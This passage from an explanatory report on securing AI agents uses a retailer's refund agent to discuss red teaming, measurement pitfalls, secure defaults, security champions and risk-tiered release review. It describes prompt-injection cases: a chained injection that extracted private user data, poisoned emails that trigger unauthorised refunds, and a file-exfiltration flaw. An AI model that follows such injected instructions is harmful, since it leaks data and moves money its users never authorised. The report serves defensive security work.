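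People still had to decide which harms mattered and invent attacks that combined several weaknesses. In one operation, the red team used prompt injections in a less widely used language to discover a system's internal Python functions. A second injection made the system write a script that called those functions, and the team ran the script to extract private user data. The team wrote the injections by hand. Engineers can turn a chain like this into a test once someone has discovered it, but a library of separate injection prompts would probably not have produced it.

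Some results also needed human judgement. The red team asked specialists to assess content in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where AI judges were less reliable. It checked an image generator for gender bias by requesting 50 images for each prompt and labelling the people in them by hand. It also played a user in distress in long conversations, but Microsoft was still working out what an acceptable response would be, so the team could not yet set a pass mark for that test.

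New products are exposed to attacks that an existing library doesn't cover. Microsoft (2026) added seven failure modes to its classification after 12 months of red teaming agents, during which its testers met some failures that the first version had not anticipated. One of the additions was tampering with the plugins, prompt templates and outside tools that agents rely on. A team that passed every test in the previous year's library would have learned little about that danger. So the retailer needs its red team to keep looking for new attacks, particularly when the support agent gets a new tool, and to add what it finds to the library.

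### How a good score can mislead

Developers can make an agent pass a test without fixing the underlying weakness. Suppose the poisoned email mentions a "linked order", and a developer adds an instruction to ignore any email containing that phrase. The test then passes, but the attack still works if the thief writes "related order" instead. Microsoft warns that fixes for individual failures often produce brittle logic that doesn't carry over to new situations.

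The security team can detect this by holding back some of the tests. It might generate 100 variants of the email, give 70 to the developers and keep 30. If the fix stops all 70 but 9 of the hidden 30 still produce a refund, the developers have probably fitted the fix to the wording they saw. The hidden tests become less reliable as the developers learn a little from every result, so the security team has to replace them from time to time.

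AI judges are another source of error. In Microsoft's validation of ASSERT, the judges typically agreed with human reviewers 80–90% of the time, while human reviewers agreed with one another about 90% of the time. That sounds close enough, but the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Suppose attacks really succeed at a rate α, and the judge correctly flags a fraction t of the successes and wrongly flags a fraction f of the failures. The success rate that the judge reports will average

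tα + f(1 − α)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of the attacks succeed against each of two systems. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports a success rate of 60% for the first and 46% for the second, because it counts more failed attacks as successes on the first and misses more successful attacks on the second. A retailer choosing between two models on these figures would wrongly conclude that the second was safer.

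As with the guardrail filters, false alarms distort the result most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the support agent's failures but wrongly flags 5% of its safe replies. If the agent fails 1% of the time, the judge flags 5.9% of its replies. If the developers then halve the true failure rate, the flagged share falls only to 5.4%, and they may conclude that their fix did nothing. The retailer can check refunds against payment records instead of using a judge, but it may still need a judge to decide whether a reply invents a returns policy. In that case, people should label a sample of each agent's replies to measure the judge's errors on that agent.

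Comparisons can also fail because one system or attack got more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method was counted as successful if any of 392 attempts on a prompt worked, while the second had only one attempt. An attack with a 1% chance of working per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. In their own experiment, they sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output highly variable. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised methods on the same model, though it used a different judge. Much of what looks like sophistication in such methods may come from repeated attempts.

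A supplier's claim that only 2% of attacks succeed means little to the retailer without the number of attempts allowed for each attack. To compare two versions of its agent, the retailer needs to test both with the same emails, number of attempts and judge.

Some tests don't measure what their labels suggest. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, they judged that one would clearly violate it if answered, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high "attack success rate" on such prompts may only mean that the model answers reasonable questions. The retailer could make the same mistake with a test email in which an angry customer demands a refund that the policy allows. The test would mark an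 agent as unsafe for correctly paying the refund. Someone who knows the refund policy should check each test before it enters the library.

These criticisms apply to rates and comparisons. A single unauthorised refund proves that the support agent has a weakness, and the developers can start fixing it before anyone estimates how often it occurs. But to compare results over time, the retailer has to save the details of each run, including the email, the software versions, the tool calls and the judge's verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues found that errors in published success rates are often impossible to correct later because the researchers didn't keep such detailed records. With these records, the retailer can rescore old runs when it discovers a fault in its judge, and a reviewer who sees a score of 97% can check which 3% failed.

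## Secure defaults and security help inside teams

A test can catch a fault in the support agent only after a developer has introduced it. The retailer could prevent some faults by giving developers a safe starting point. This works best for choices that should be the same in every product, such as where to keep passwords. Whether an agent should handle refunds at all depends on the product, so the security team also has to help the people who make that choice.

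### A template for the support agent

Suppose the agent's developers begin with an empty folder. They need a key for the payment system, and the quickest place to put it is in the code, where anyone who can read the code can copy it. They also need order records, and asking for the whole database is simpler than asking for part of it. They postpone logging until after launch. The agent still works, so the developers may never notice these shortcuts.

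The security team could offer a template instead, a small working agent with the safe choices already made:

| Decision | Likely shortcut | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Which orders can the agent see? | All of them | Only those of the customer who wrote in |
| Where does the payment key go? | In the code | In a secrets store that the model can't read |
| What does the agent log? | Whatever the developers remember | Every tool call and refund request |
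| How much can it refund? | Any amount, to any card | Up to $100, to the card that paid |

The developers still write the agent's instructions, but they no longer have to think about payment keys. They can change a setting if they have a reason, and the project's history will record the change. The refund limit belongs in the payment system, because a developer could delete it from the agent's code by accident.

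Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design at Google*, compares safe design with an extension cord. A cord with a plug at each end would carry current, but anyone who plugged it into the wall before connecting the other end would be holding a plug with live prongs. A warning label probably wouldn't help much. With a socket at one end, people can connect the cord safely in any order.

Defaults also save reviewers work. If developers have to write their own code to check who is making each request, a single omission can let an intruder in, and a reviewer has to reread all the checks at every release. Kern recommends putting the check in the framework, the shared code that developers build their applications on. The reviewer then inspects the framework once for all the applications that use it, and afterwards reviews only changes to the framework.

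### How Google nearly eliminated a web flaw

The strongest evidence for secure defaults concerns cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another person's browser. For example, an online shop's search page might display whatever search term appears in the link. An attacker can then post a link with code in place of the search term. When a customer clicks it, the browser runs the code as if the shop had written it, and the code can read the customer's private information on the site.

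Developers can prevent XSS by cleaning text before they display it. But in a large application the text may pass through several servers and databases first, and sooner or later someone forgets. Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, describe how Google stopped relying on developers' memories:

1. Security engineers listed the browser functions that can run text as code. They changed the compiler, the program that prepares code for use, so that it rejects those functions.
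2. They wrote replacement functions that refuse ordinary text and accept only values of special "safe" types.
3. Developers can create a safe value only with approved functions, which check or clean the text.

Code must compile before Google allows it into its shared repository, so a developer who forgets to clean some text gets an error within moments, and the compiler tries to suggest a correction. If the safe functions can't do what a developer needs, a security engineer reviews the code and can add it to a list of exemptions.

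Wang and colleagues followed one product whose developers adopted the method early. Outside researchers reported 10 XSS flaws of the relevant kind in the year before adoption, 2 in the year of adoption and 1 in the year after. If each of the 11 flaws from the years before and after adoption had been equally likely to turn up in either year, the chance of finding one or fewer in the later year would be 0.6%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the drop, but a team that volunteers to go first may also be improving its security in other ways.

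After Google made the checks compulsory in 2018, XSS made up a falling share of the serious flaws that outsiders reported across the company. A growing share of the remaining XSS flaws came from old code that didn't use the safe functions, even though the amount of such code was shrinking. If outside researchers had lost interest in XSS, reports about old and new code should have fallen together. Google ran no controlled experiment, but a working default would produce this pattern.

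More recent figures are better still. Google's *Secure by Design* reports that hundreds of complex applications built on its most secure frameworks together averaged less than one XSS report a year over three years. These frameworks switch on 21 protections by default, and the security team maintains them all. Google also says that products built on the frameworks launch sooner because part of their launch review is automated.

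The exemptions created little work. Developers submitted about 10,000 changes involving JavaScript files each week, but the security engineers received fewer than eight exemption requests a week on average during the first months of large-scale adoption. Rewriting old code was more work and took the few dozen front-end engineers on the early product about a year.

Google had advantages that the retailer may lack. Nearly all its code is in one repository, everyone uses the same build tools, and another developer must review each change. Wang and colleagues expect adoption to take more work where these conditions are missing. They also admit that a developer can deliberately trick the compiler, so the method protects against mistakes much better than against sabotage.

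### Netflix's paved road

Google's compiler checks are compulsory, but Netflix made its defaults optional and tried to make them convenient enough that developers would choose them anyway. In *Security for High Velocity Engineering*, Chan, who ran security at Netflix for many years, calls this a paved road, in which central teams maintain well-supported solutions to common problems. Chan didn't want Netflix's engineers to think "security first". Early data showed that engineers stayed for about 18 to 24 months on average, and Chan preferred that they spend that time on the work they were hired to do.

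Stored secrets were an early test of this approach. Around 2011, Chan kept finding passwords and cloud keys in Netflix's code but didn't tell developers to remove them, because the company had no good alternative. If he had, each team would have invented its own, probably insecure, solution. The security team extended an existing encryption service to store secrets, encouraged developers to use it, and only then began reporting secrets in code as faults. This order left known weaknesses in place for a while. For a key that would let an attacker empty the support agent's refund account, the retailer should probably accept a clumsy temporary fix instead of waiting.

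By 2022, a Netflix developer could go from an empty project to a live application with secure login in less than 10 minutes, usually without a manual security review. Thomas (2022) explains in *Productizing Security For Leverage and Scale* that developers had previously faced too many requirements, which checklists made worse. The security team realised that reliable login reduced the risk of an entire application, so it concentrated on making reliable login easy to add. Thomas gives much of the credit to the developer productivity group. This suggests that the retailer could put security settings into a tool its developers already want to use.

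Netflix's experience is good evidence that a secure default can be fast. Thomas doesn't give failure rates for applications on and off the paved road, so the evidence that defaults prevent flaws comes mainly from Google.

### How much carries over to prompt injection

A browser reliably displays text without running it if the developer has prepared the text correctly, and Google's compiler checks that preparation throughout the code. A language model enforces no boundary between instructions and data, so a compiler has nothing comparable to check.

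Some defaults make prompt injection harder. Microsoft uses "spotlighting", a technique that helps a model distinguish trusted from untrusted text. The retailer's template could apply it to every incoming email. The model might still follow an attacker's instructions in an email, so spotlighting can lower the success rate of attacks but not rule them out.

The retailer can rule out some of the consequences. Kern describes security in terms of invariants, which are properties that hold whatever users or attackers do. The payment system's ban on refunds to new cards is one, even though nobody can guarantee that the agent will never request such a refund. If the order system releases only the sender's own records, a stranger can't trick the agent into revealing another customer's address from that system. The order system must identify the sender without relying on the agent, which could be fooled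 into supplying the wrong name.

These limits don't control what the agent writes. An attacker could still make it insult a customer or promise compensation, and permission settings can't filter out false statements. Google's figure of less than one report a year therefore can't be used to forecast results for AI agents. With a good template, the retailer should expect some injections to succeed but to do much less damage.

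### Upkeep and teams that don't use the default

When developers copy a template, each team has to install every improvement itself, as with a code library. Google avoids this by keeping protections in shared frameworks and updating them centrally, usually without any work by the application's owners. The retailer could do the same by making the template a thin layer of code that calls a shared component for logging and secrets. Thomas warns that updates can feel like migrations when they should feel like upgrades, and developers who dread them will put them off.

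The template saves time overall only if enough teams use it. Suppose it takes 400 hours to build and 120 hours a year to maintain, and saves each product team 50 hours in its first year. The retailer then needs 11 teams to use it to break even that year. It would save 1,480 hours if all 40 of its teams used the template, but lose 220 if only six did. Preventing one expensive incident could justify that loss, though the template would prevent fewer incidents with six teams using it than with 40.

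Low adoption can mean that the security team solved the wrong problem. Thomas mentions a secure storage service at Netflix that failed because it didn't address the difficulty developers had. The retailer's security team could watch two or three developers build an agent before designing a template. It should also record which applications use each default, since otherwise it can't tell whether a default is unpopular or ineffective.

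Some teams have good reasons not to use the default. The retailer might have a telephone agent that has to look up customers who can't remember their email address or order number, and the template's narrow permissions would make that agent useless. Thomas warns that a paved road can quickly alienate teams that are different by necessity. If teams must accept the whole template or none of it, the telephone team will also lose the secrets store and the logging, which would have suited it. Separate components would let it replace only the permissions.

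The few applications without the default can account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose 36 of the retailer's 40 applications use the template and each have a 1% chance of a serious incident each year, while the other four each have a 10% chance. On average, the 36 will have 0.36 incidents a year and the four will have 0.40. Google's data showed a similar pattern, with XSS becoming concentrated in old code. The security team should therefore spend much of the time it saves on the teams that the template doesn't suit. Thomas adds that the model may not work well if security engineers are still responsible for the failures of people who chose not to use their tools.

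### Environments for research teams

A template for products would get in a research team's way. Suppose the retailer's researchers are training a small model to match emails to orders. They need thousands of real emails, and they have to change the model itself. They may also want to make a model worse on purpose, for example by training it to follow every instruction it reads, to check whether the payment limits still hold.

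The most useful default for researchers is an isolated environment where they can run unsafe experiments without asking permission. It would have no connection to the internet or to the live mail and payment systems, but would include copies of those systems with invented customers. Researchers could open one in a few minutes. If they had to apply for a security review before each experiment, they would be tempted to use an ordinary, connected computer instead.

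Data and model weights need separate access limits. A researcher could get access to emails for one project, with names and addresses removed where the experiment doesn't need them, and that access could expire when the project ends. Many researchers may need to run a model, but few need to copy its weights elsewhere, so the default could allow running the model and block copying its weights. The logs and the off switch should be outside the test environment, where the model under test can't alter them.

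Laboratories and cloud companies have described some controls of this kind, including the stricter isolation and encrypted model copies that OpenAI introduced for Astra. Microsoft reports that it improved how it handles passwords and sensitive data in AI development, partly through access controls and automated scanning. Its updated security practices also cover logging and reliable ways to shut systems down. AWS says that even its most privileged administrators can't reach customers' data or programs on rented machines that use its Nitro system. That would protect a research team's model weights from AWS staff, but not from someone who had stolen a researcher's password.

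These are companies' descriptions of their own controls, and they don't include measurements of how many thefts or escapes the controls prevent. Coverage can also be incomplete. In October 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's central monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs when METR began its assessment. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to them. Such gaps would be less likely if research environments started monitoring automatically when opened, because nobody would have to remember to connect them.

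### AWS's Security Guardians

Templates don't cover every security question about a new product, and a central security team may not have time to answer the rest. Amazon Web Services (AWS) requires an independent security review before every launch, including new features and hardware. Its product teams grew faster than its security teams, until they were building more than the reviewers could examine. AWS concluded that hiring alone would never let the reviewers keep up.

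The Security Guardians programme trains developers to act as security champions in their own teams. Guardians are volunteers who keep their ordinary jobs. They get involved while the team is still designing the product, often by starting a threat model, which is an analysis of what could go wrong and how an attacker might cause it. They then help make sure that developers build the protections the threat model calls for, and they take part in security testing.

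Before a product goes to the central team, the guardian reviews its design documents, threat model and automated scan results, and judges whether it is ready for specialists to attack it. If the support agent's team had a guardian, that person might notice that the threat model omits delivery notes, and the team could correct it before the central review began.

AWS moved much of the preparation for security reviews into product teams, but an engineer from the central team, not the guardian, still carries out the final review. AWS's security chief says this reviewer can approve or block any release. The product team remains accountable for the product's security. Reviewers also record feedback on the guardians' submissions so that guardians can learn what they missed.

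AWS reports that the programme led to 22.5% fewer medium and high severity findings in security reviews, and that reviewing a new service or feature took about 26.9% less time. If that saving is in reviewers' working time, the same staff could complete about 37% more reviews. The retailer's reviewers can complete 10 reviews a week. With the same saving, and 9.5 submissions arriving each week, teams would get a decision in little more than a day on average, instead of two weeks.

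However, AWS doesn't explain how it made the comparison, which is also hard to interpret because the developers involved were volunteers. A developer who volunteers for security work probably belongs to a team that already cares about security. AWS's *How to build a Security Guardians program to distribute security ownership* reports that the company started with people its reviewers already knew were interested in security.

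An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose guardians have no effect, and careful teams average 6 findings per review while other teams average 10. If 80% of the teams with a guardian are careful, compared with 30% of the rest, the teams with guardians will average 6.8 findings and the others 8.8. The average for teams with guardians would then be 23% lower, almost exactly the difference AWS reports, even though guardians have no effect in this example.

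Even a fair comparison wouldn't show why there were fewer findings. Guardians may have helped developers remove faults early, as AWS believes. But reviewers who trust a guardian might also look less carefully, which would reduce both the findings and the review time. Data on faults found after launch would help to distinguish these explanations, but AWS doesn't report it.

The retailer could run a better test on its own teams. If 20 teams have volunteers, it could choose ten at random to start now and let the other ten start in six months. All 20 would have a keen developer, so a difference in faults after launch would be much better evidence that the programme works. With so few teams, only a large effect could be distinguished from chance.

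Guardians also take more staff time than they appear to. AWS says the programme spreads security knowledge without additional staff, but each guardian spends an average of 3.5 hours a month on security work, and each review takes about four hours. If the retailer had 40 guardians who also did all the work on 9.5 reviews a week, they would spend about 70 hours a week on security. Product teams would then be doing nearly two full-time jobs' worth of work instead of the security team. This could still be worthwhile, because guardians know their own products and can act before a mistake becomes expensive.

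### Security champions without time or authority

The little independent research on champions is less encouraging. Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Security Champions Without Support*, followed five development teams at a large online retailer that had appointed champions. They measured which security practices each team adopted and conducted 15 interviews with champions and developers. Adoption varied widely between teams. The champions differed in their knowledge and commitment but agreed that neither the company's security experts nor its managers gave them enough support.

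Five teams are too few to show how well champions work in general, and the study doesn't contradict AWS's results. AWS gives its guardians training, instructions for each stage of a review and regular access to security engineers. Sasse and colleagues studied champions who felt they lacked such help, and concluded that companies have to do more than appoint someone. *Facilitating Security Champions in software projects* draws on a survey of 73 champions and 11 interviews at a large Norwegian software company. It found that champions' motivations and duties differed notably, and noted that researchers still know little about whether champions are effective. Because their duties differ so much, an average measure of their effectiveness would be hard to interpret.

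Hocke and Cano point out in *Security Champions* that champions have no formal authority over their teammates or their team's priorities. The support agent's champion might find a serious weakness, and the product manager might still decide that the holiday launch comes first. The champion needs a quick way to take that disagreement to someone more senior. AWS encourages all employees to raise possible security problems even when they aren't sure, which should make escalation easier.

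Volunteer champions are also hard to keep. OWASP's *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs* describes a company that restarted its programme and still struggled to retain people. A more successful company chose champions for their interest, offered training at several levels and let them help build security tools. AWS tries to keep its guardians with awards, coloured belts for experience, and a quarterly newsletter to senior leaders about their work. Recognition from managers probably matters most when it affects promotion, since champions otherwise do extra work that their managers may see as a distraction.

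A list of names can hide these problems. *Security champions* (2025), the UK Health Security Agency's standard for its own teams, addresses this by calling for champions to get time and training. It rates a team green if its champion is trained and active, amber if the champion is not actively involved, and red if there is no champion. The retailer could go further and reserve four hours a month in each champion's schedule. If a team can't spare that time, the security team could lend it an engineer. AWS suggests embedding security engineers in product teams as an alternative, especially where reporting lines and accountability are important.

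### Questioning a design before building it

Chan would rather improve developers' tools than train developers who may leave within two years. That makes sense for XSS, which a framework can nearly eliminate. It is less convincing for agents, because someone still has to decide what an agent should read and be able to do. A template can make narrow access the easy choice, but the product team has to recognise when an exception would be dangerous.

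To train engineers in these decisions, Microsoft developed new methods of threat modelling for agents and taught them in internal workshops that drew more than 3,000 engineers. The methods cover dangers that older threat models might miss, such as an attacker planting false information in an agent's memory or one agent interfering with another. Microsoft also has responsible AI champions in its product groups who help colleagues apply its rules day to day. The retailer could get a better idea of whether training leads to safer agents by counting how many risky permissions teams remove before a reviewer asks them to, since workshop attendance doesn't show this.

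Few companies can send an expert to every design meeting, so Microsoft also built Clarity, a tool that presents some of the questions an expert would ask. Microsoft released it as open-source software alongside RAMPART because the company had found that the most expensive safety failures usually began with design decisions that nobody had questioned early enough. When a red team finally discovers such a problem, the developers may have to redesign a nearly finished system.

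Clarity discusses the problem with the team before discussing solutions. In Microsoft's example, a team wants to let several people edit a document at once. Clarity asks whether the editors need to see one another typing, or whether it is enough that nobody loses work. Only having to prevent lost work could lead to a much simpler design, which would fail in different ways.

A similar question could change the design of the support agent. The retailer's developers have assumed that the agent must issue refunds itself because customers should get them quickly. If customers would be happy to wait an hour, the agent could prepare each refund for an employee to confirm. A hidden instruction would then produce a bad suggestion, which the employee might catch. The retailer would have to pay for the employee's time, and a tired employee might confirm everything, but the retailer could weigh these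 drawbacks against the risks of letting the agent issue refunds itself before anyone had written the payment code.

Once the team has a design, Clarity uses several AI "thinkers" to independently look for ways it could fail. One might consider attackers while another considers human error or daily operations. The team then groups related failures, traces their causes and plans how to respond. The thinkers could share blind spots, particularly if they run on the same model, so even a list of 30 failures could miss important ones. Microsoft's announcement doesn't compare projects that used Clarity with projects that didn't.

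Clarity saves the results as plain text files alongside the code, including the options the team rejected and why. It can also summarise them for a reviewer. Suppose the retailer's developers later decide that the agent should change delivery addresses as well as issue refunds. They would update the problem description, and Clarity would warn them that the failure analysis may be out of date. They can ignore the warning, and probably will if the launch is days away and they haven't been given time to repeat the analysis.

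## Combining shared tools with review of the riskiest releases

Most of the retailer's releases don't need approval from outside the team that built them. A tool that drafts meeting notes can launch as soon as it passes the shared tests, while an agent that pays refunds should wait for a reviewer. AWS sends every launch to a central reviewer, but a company with fewer security staff has to choose which releases to review, and risk tiers give it a rule for doing so within minutes.

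### Sorting releases into tiers

The product team starts by answering a few questions. They should ask for facts that anyone can check, such as whether the application has permission to call the payment system, and not for opinions about risk. The retailer might ask:

1. Does the application read text from outside the company?
2. Can it see personal data about customers or staff?
3. Can it move money, change an account or delete records?
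4. If so, does an employee approve each of those actions?

Software then applies fixed rules to the answers. "Don't know" counts as the riskier answer, so a team can't launch quickly by failing to find out what its agent may do.

| Tier | Releases | Requirements before launch |
|---|---|---|
| High | Can take the actions in question 3 without an employee's approval | All the middle-tier requirements, an attack by the red team and a reviewer's approval |
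| Middle | Others that read outside text or see personal data | All the low-tier requirements, the guardrail service, the injection tests and a named risk owner |
| Low | Everything else | The secure template, the standard tests and an entry in a central register |

Two versions of the support agent might use the same model and read the same mailbox. One drafts replies for an employee to edit and send, and has no access to the payment system. The other answers customers itself and pays refunds of up to $100. Both read strangers' emails and see order records, so neither belongs in the low tier. The drafting version goes into the middle tier and can launch on the day it passes its tests, while the refund version goes into the high tier and has to wait for the red team and a reviewer.

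The retailer could launch the drafting version first and have it recommend refunds without paying them. After a month, the reviewer could compare its recommendations with employees' decisions. That would be better evidence about the refund version than invented emails, and customers would already be getting faster replies.

The security team also has to check the answers. Software can compare some of them with the application's permission settings, and a security engineer can examine a random sample of the rest. If the settings show that a "drafting" agent can call the payment system, the software should move the agent to the high tier straight away.

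A release stays in its tier only while the answers remain true. The build process can detect a new permission or a new source of text and send the application back through the questions. Other changes appear only once the application is in use. If employees send 99% of the agent's drafts unedited within five seconds, they have probably stopped reading them, and the retailer should treat the drafting version as an agent that writes to customers unsupervised. A serious incident should also move an application up a tier until someone has found the cause.

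Waiting times rise steeply when reviewers are near full capacity, so not sending them low- and middle-tier releases also shortens the wait for the refund agent.

### Microsoft's release reviews

Microsoft uses a similar system on a much larger scale. From July 2025 to June 2026 it handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases, or about ten every working day. It also handled more than 450 cases in its Sensitive Uses programme, which examines uses of AI that could seriously affect people. The programme has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, so almost a quarter came in that year.

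Microsoft employees answer a small set of factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements for their kind of release. The company rewrote the sorting rules during the year to help non-specialists, and added quality control to check that each assessment suited the release. It doesn't list the questions or explain how the quality control works.

The EU's AI Act bans certain practices, such as social scoring. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company sent its engineering teams questions to find out whether any existing product might involve a banned practice. Experts read the answers and contacted teams when something was unclear. Microsoft kept the questions in its central workflow tool for teams that build new systems.

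Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes core requirements that always apply and others for particular situations. Agents and emotionally sensitive conversations each have their own set, so Microsoft can tighten its rules for agents without rewriting the rest. Product teams run basic evaluations themselves, and central teams run further tests on high-impact products. During the year, Microsoft extended its central testing platform to cover more capabilities, risks and measures of quality. The red team concentrates on new and high-impact technology.

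A product needs a Sensitive Use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could lead to any of these:

- a serious effect on someone's legal status or opportunities in life, as with a system that decides who gets priority for healthcare
- significant physical or psychological injury, as with safety alerts in a factory
- a restriction of human rights, as with cameras and image recognition that could discourage people from assembling in public.

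If the retailer copied this list, its refund agent might not be reviewed, because a mistaken $100 refund injures nobody and restricts nobody's rights. Each company needs criteria that match the harm its own products can do.

Microsoft applies its 30% agentic share to two different groups of cases. In the summary of its release work, the share covers the nearly 2,500 generative AI cases, which implies about 750 agentic cases. In two more detailed passages, it covers the Sensitive Use cases, which implies about 135. One of these passages specifies what Microsoft counted, including agents that operate a computer. The detailed version is more likely to be right. Both groups could have the same share, but 30% is not a reliable figure for the proportion of Microsoft's AI releases that are agents.

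Copilot Cowork is one of the agents that went through a Sensitive Use review. It carries out office tasks such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. Microsoft says that Cowork qualified because of its agentic capabilities, but not which of the three criteria it met. The Sensitive Uses team and the red team identified the main risks as prompt injection, harmful content, inaccurate work and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The product team then wrote its own tests for these risks and added several controls:

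- Cowork can use only the data and permissions that its user already has.
- It needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request.
- It treats outside text with caution and warns the user about suspected injections.

The exception in the second control is convenient but weakens it, because a user who asks Cowork to "answer these emails and send the replies" has approved the replies before anyone has read them.

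Microsoft gave customers early access to Cowork in late March 2026 and released it generally in June. In May, Willison (2026) described in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* how an apparently harmless action that Cowork could take without approval might combine with other features to leak a user's files. The review and tests had not prevented this flaw, but the staged release at least meant that fewer customers were exposed when it came to light.

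Microsoft describes the reviews as more rigorous and more efficient than before, but it publishes neither refusal rates nor review times for these programmes, so outsiders have no figures to check either claim. It also reports a "higher degree of resistance" in Cowork's tests without giving a success rate or a baseline. A refusal rate would be as ambiguous as the approval rates of the boards that the FCA studied. The number of serious faults that appeared after launch in each tier would be more useful, since a high number in the lower tiers would suggest that the sorting rules were missing dangerous products.

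### Meta's automated assessments

Meta has applied automation to more reviews and has been more open about wanting fewer manual ones. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that the company intended to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, which cover dangers such as privacy violations, harm to children and the spread of false information. Until then, human assessors had to approve an update before it reached users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team could launch after confirming that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default.

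Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that human experts would still handle new and complex issues. The documents also showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Some decisions in those areas may be routine, but a team could easily mistake a serious one for a routine one.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report in an interview with the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists (*Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*). He said that AI is not making risk decisions at Meta. He confirmed that there would be a questionnaire and an instant decision, but said the software would apply rules people had written in advance, for example on deleting data. It would send flagged issues, and anything the rules didn't cover, to a person.

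These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Software can apply a rule about deleting data without judging any risk, but the rule helps only if it is applied to the right products, and that depends on the questionnaire. If a team describes a feature wrongly, or an AI system misreads the description, people may not notice that a different rule should have applied. Deciding which rules apply to a product is therefore the most important risk decision, even if a person wrote every rule.

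Allyn and Bond note that Meta judges the product teams who fill in the questionnaire partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told them that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Krieger saw room for more automation but expected the quality of reviews to suffer if Meta took it too far.

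In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit them afterwards, while people would still review high-risk or novel updates. Meta can't exempt low-risk updates from review because a 2020 order from the US Federal Trade Commission requires it to assess each new or modified product, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. In November, Senator Blumenthal's office (2025) published a letter accusing Meta of drastic cuts to its safety staff, including staff for reviews that the commission requires. The letter mainly concerned fraudulent advertising, and the cuts alone don't prove that the reviews got worse.

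By March 2026, Meta had made AI central to the process. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that AI does a first pass in most cases and experts double-check its work. Protti wants manual processes to be the fallback and says the programme finds risks earlier, but gives no error rates and does not say whether experts check every case before launch or only some of them later.

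Meta's *Privacy progress update* reports that the company reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If software handled 90% of these reviews, people would do the other 180 and could audit a sample of the 1,620 that software handled. Auditing after launch suits changes that Meta can reverse, such as a new button, but not a feature that might expose private messages.

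When a new product doesn't fit Meta's existing requirements, senior experts decide what it needs, and Meta turns their decision into a requirement for later products. This practice is well worth copying. If the reviewer of the retailer's first refund agent insisted that it send refunds only to the card used for the purchase, the retailer could add that limit to its requirements, where the next team would find it on the first day. The reviewer would then have more time for whatever was new about the second agent.

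### A portfolio of 400 releases

Neither company publishes enough data to show how many flaws its system prevents, but an invented example can show what that number depends on. In this example, a company makes 400 AI releases a year, and 40 of them contain one serious flaw each.

If reviewers examine all 400 releases and find half of the flaws, 20 remain. But reviewers who have to rush through that many might find only a fifth, which leaves 32.

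Now suppose the company relies on shared tools instead. Teams responsible for 80% of the flaws use them, and the tools remove 70% of those teams' flaws. The number left is

40 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 17.6

The tools therefore do slightly better than careful review of everything. Finally, the company adds a review of the riskiest tenth of its releases. These 40 releases contain 40% of the remaining flaws, or about 7. Reviewers with time to be thorough find 60% of those, which removes another 4.2 flaws and leaves 13.4.

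Removing 4.2 flaws may seem a poor return on 40 reviews. But a flaw in an agent that pays refunds usually does more damage than one in a tool that drafts meeting notes. Suppose each flaw in the riskiest tenth does ten times as much harm as a flaw elsewhere. In general, if the reviewed releases hold a share s of the flaws, each of those flaws does m times the usual harm, and reviewers find a fraction d of them, then the share of harm that review removes is

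smd / (sm + 1 − s)

With s = 0.4, m = 10 and d = 0.6, this is 2.4/4.6, or 52%. The review removes about a quarter of the remaining flaws but about half of the remaining harm.

In the table, each flaw in the riskiest tenth of releases counts as 10 units of harm, and each other flaw counts as 1. The riskiest tenth is assumed to hold 40% of the flaws both before and after teams use the tools.

| Arrangement | Flaws left | Harm left |
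|---|---|---|
| No tools and no review | 40 | 184 |
| Rushed review of everything | 32 | 147 |
| Careful review of everything | 20 | 92 |
| Tools alone | 17.6 | 81 |
| Tools and review of the riskiest tenth | 13.4 | 39 |
| The same, but reviewers find only 20% | 16.2 | 67 |

The company could also combine the tools with a careful review of all 400 releases. If reviewers still found half of the flaws, 8.8 flaws and 40 units of harm would remain. That is fewer flaws than if they reviewed only the 40 riskiest releases, but about the same amount of harm. At half a day each, 400 reviews would take 200 working days, while spending two days on each of the 40 riskiest releases would take 80.

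These results depend heavily on how well the company identifies its riskiest releases. If it chose a tenth of its releases for review at random, those releases would account for about a tenth of the flaws and of the harm, and the same reviewers would remove only 6% of each.

The example also suggests that the questionnaire could ask whether a team uses the shared tools. As with secure defaults, much of the remaining risk lies with the teams that don't. They start with only 8 of the 40 flaws, but they have 8 of the 17.6 that remain after the other teams use the tools. A company could therefore send more of these teams' releases to a reviewer, which would also give teams a reason to adopt the tools.

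### When reviewers rely on the same tests

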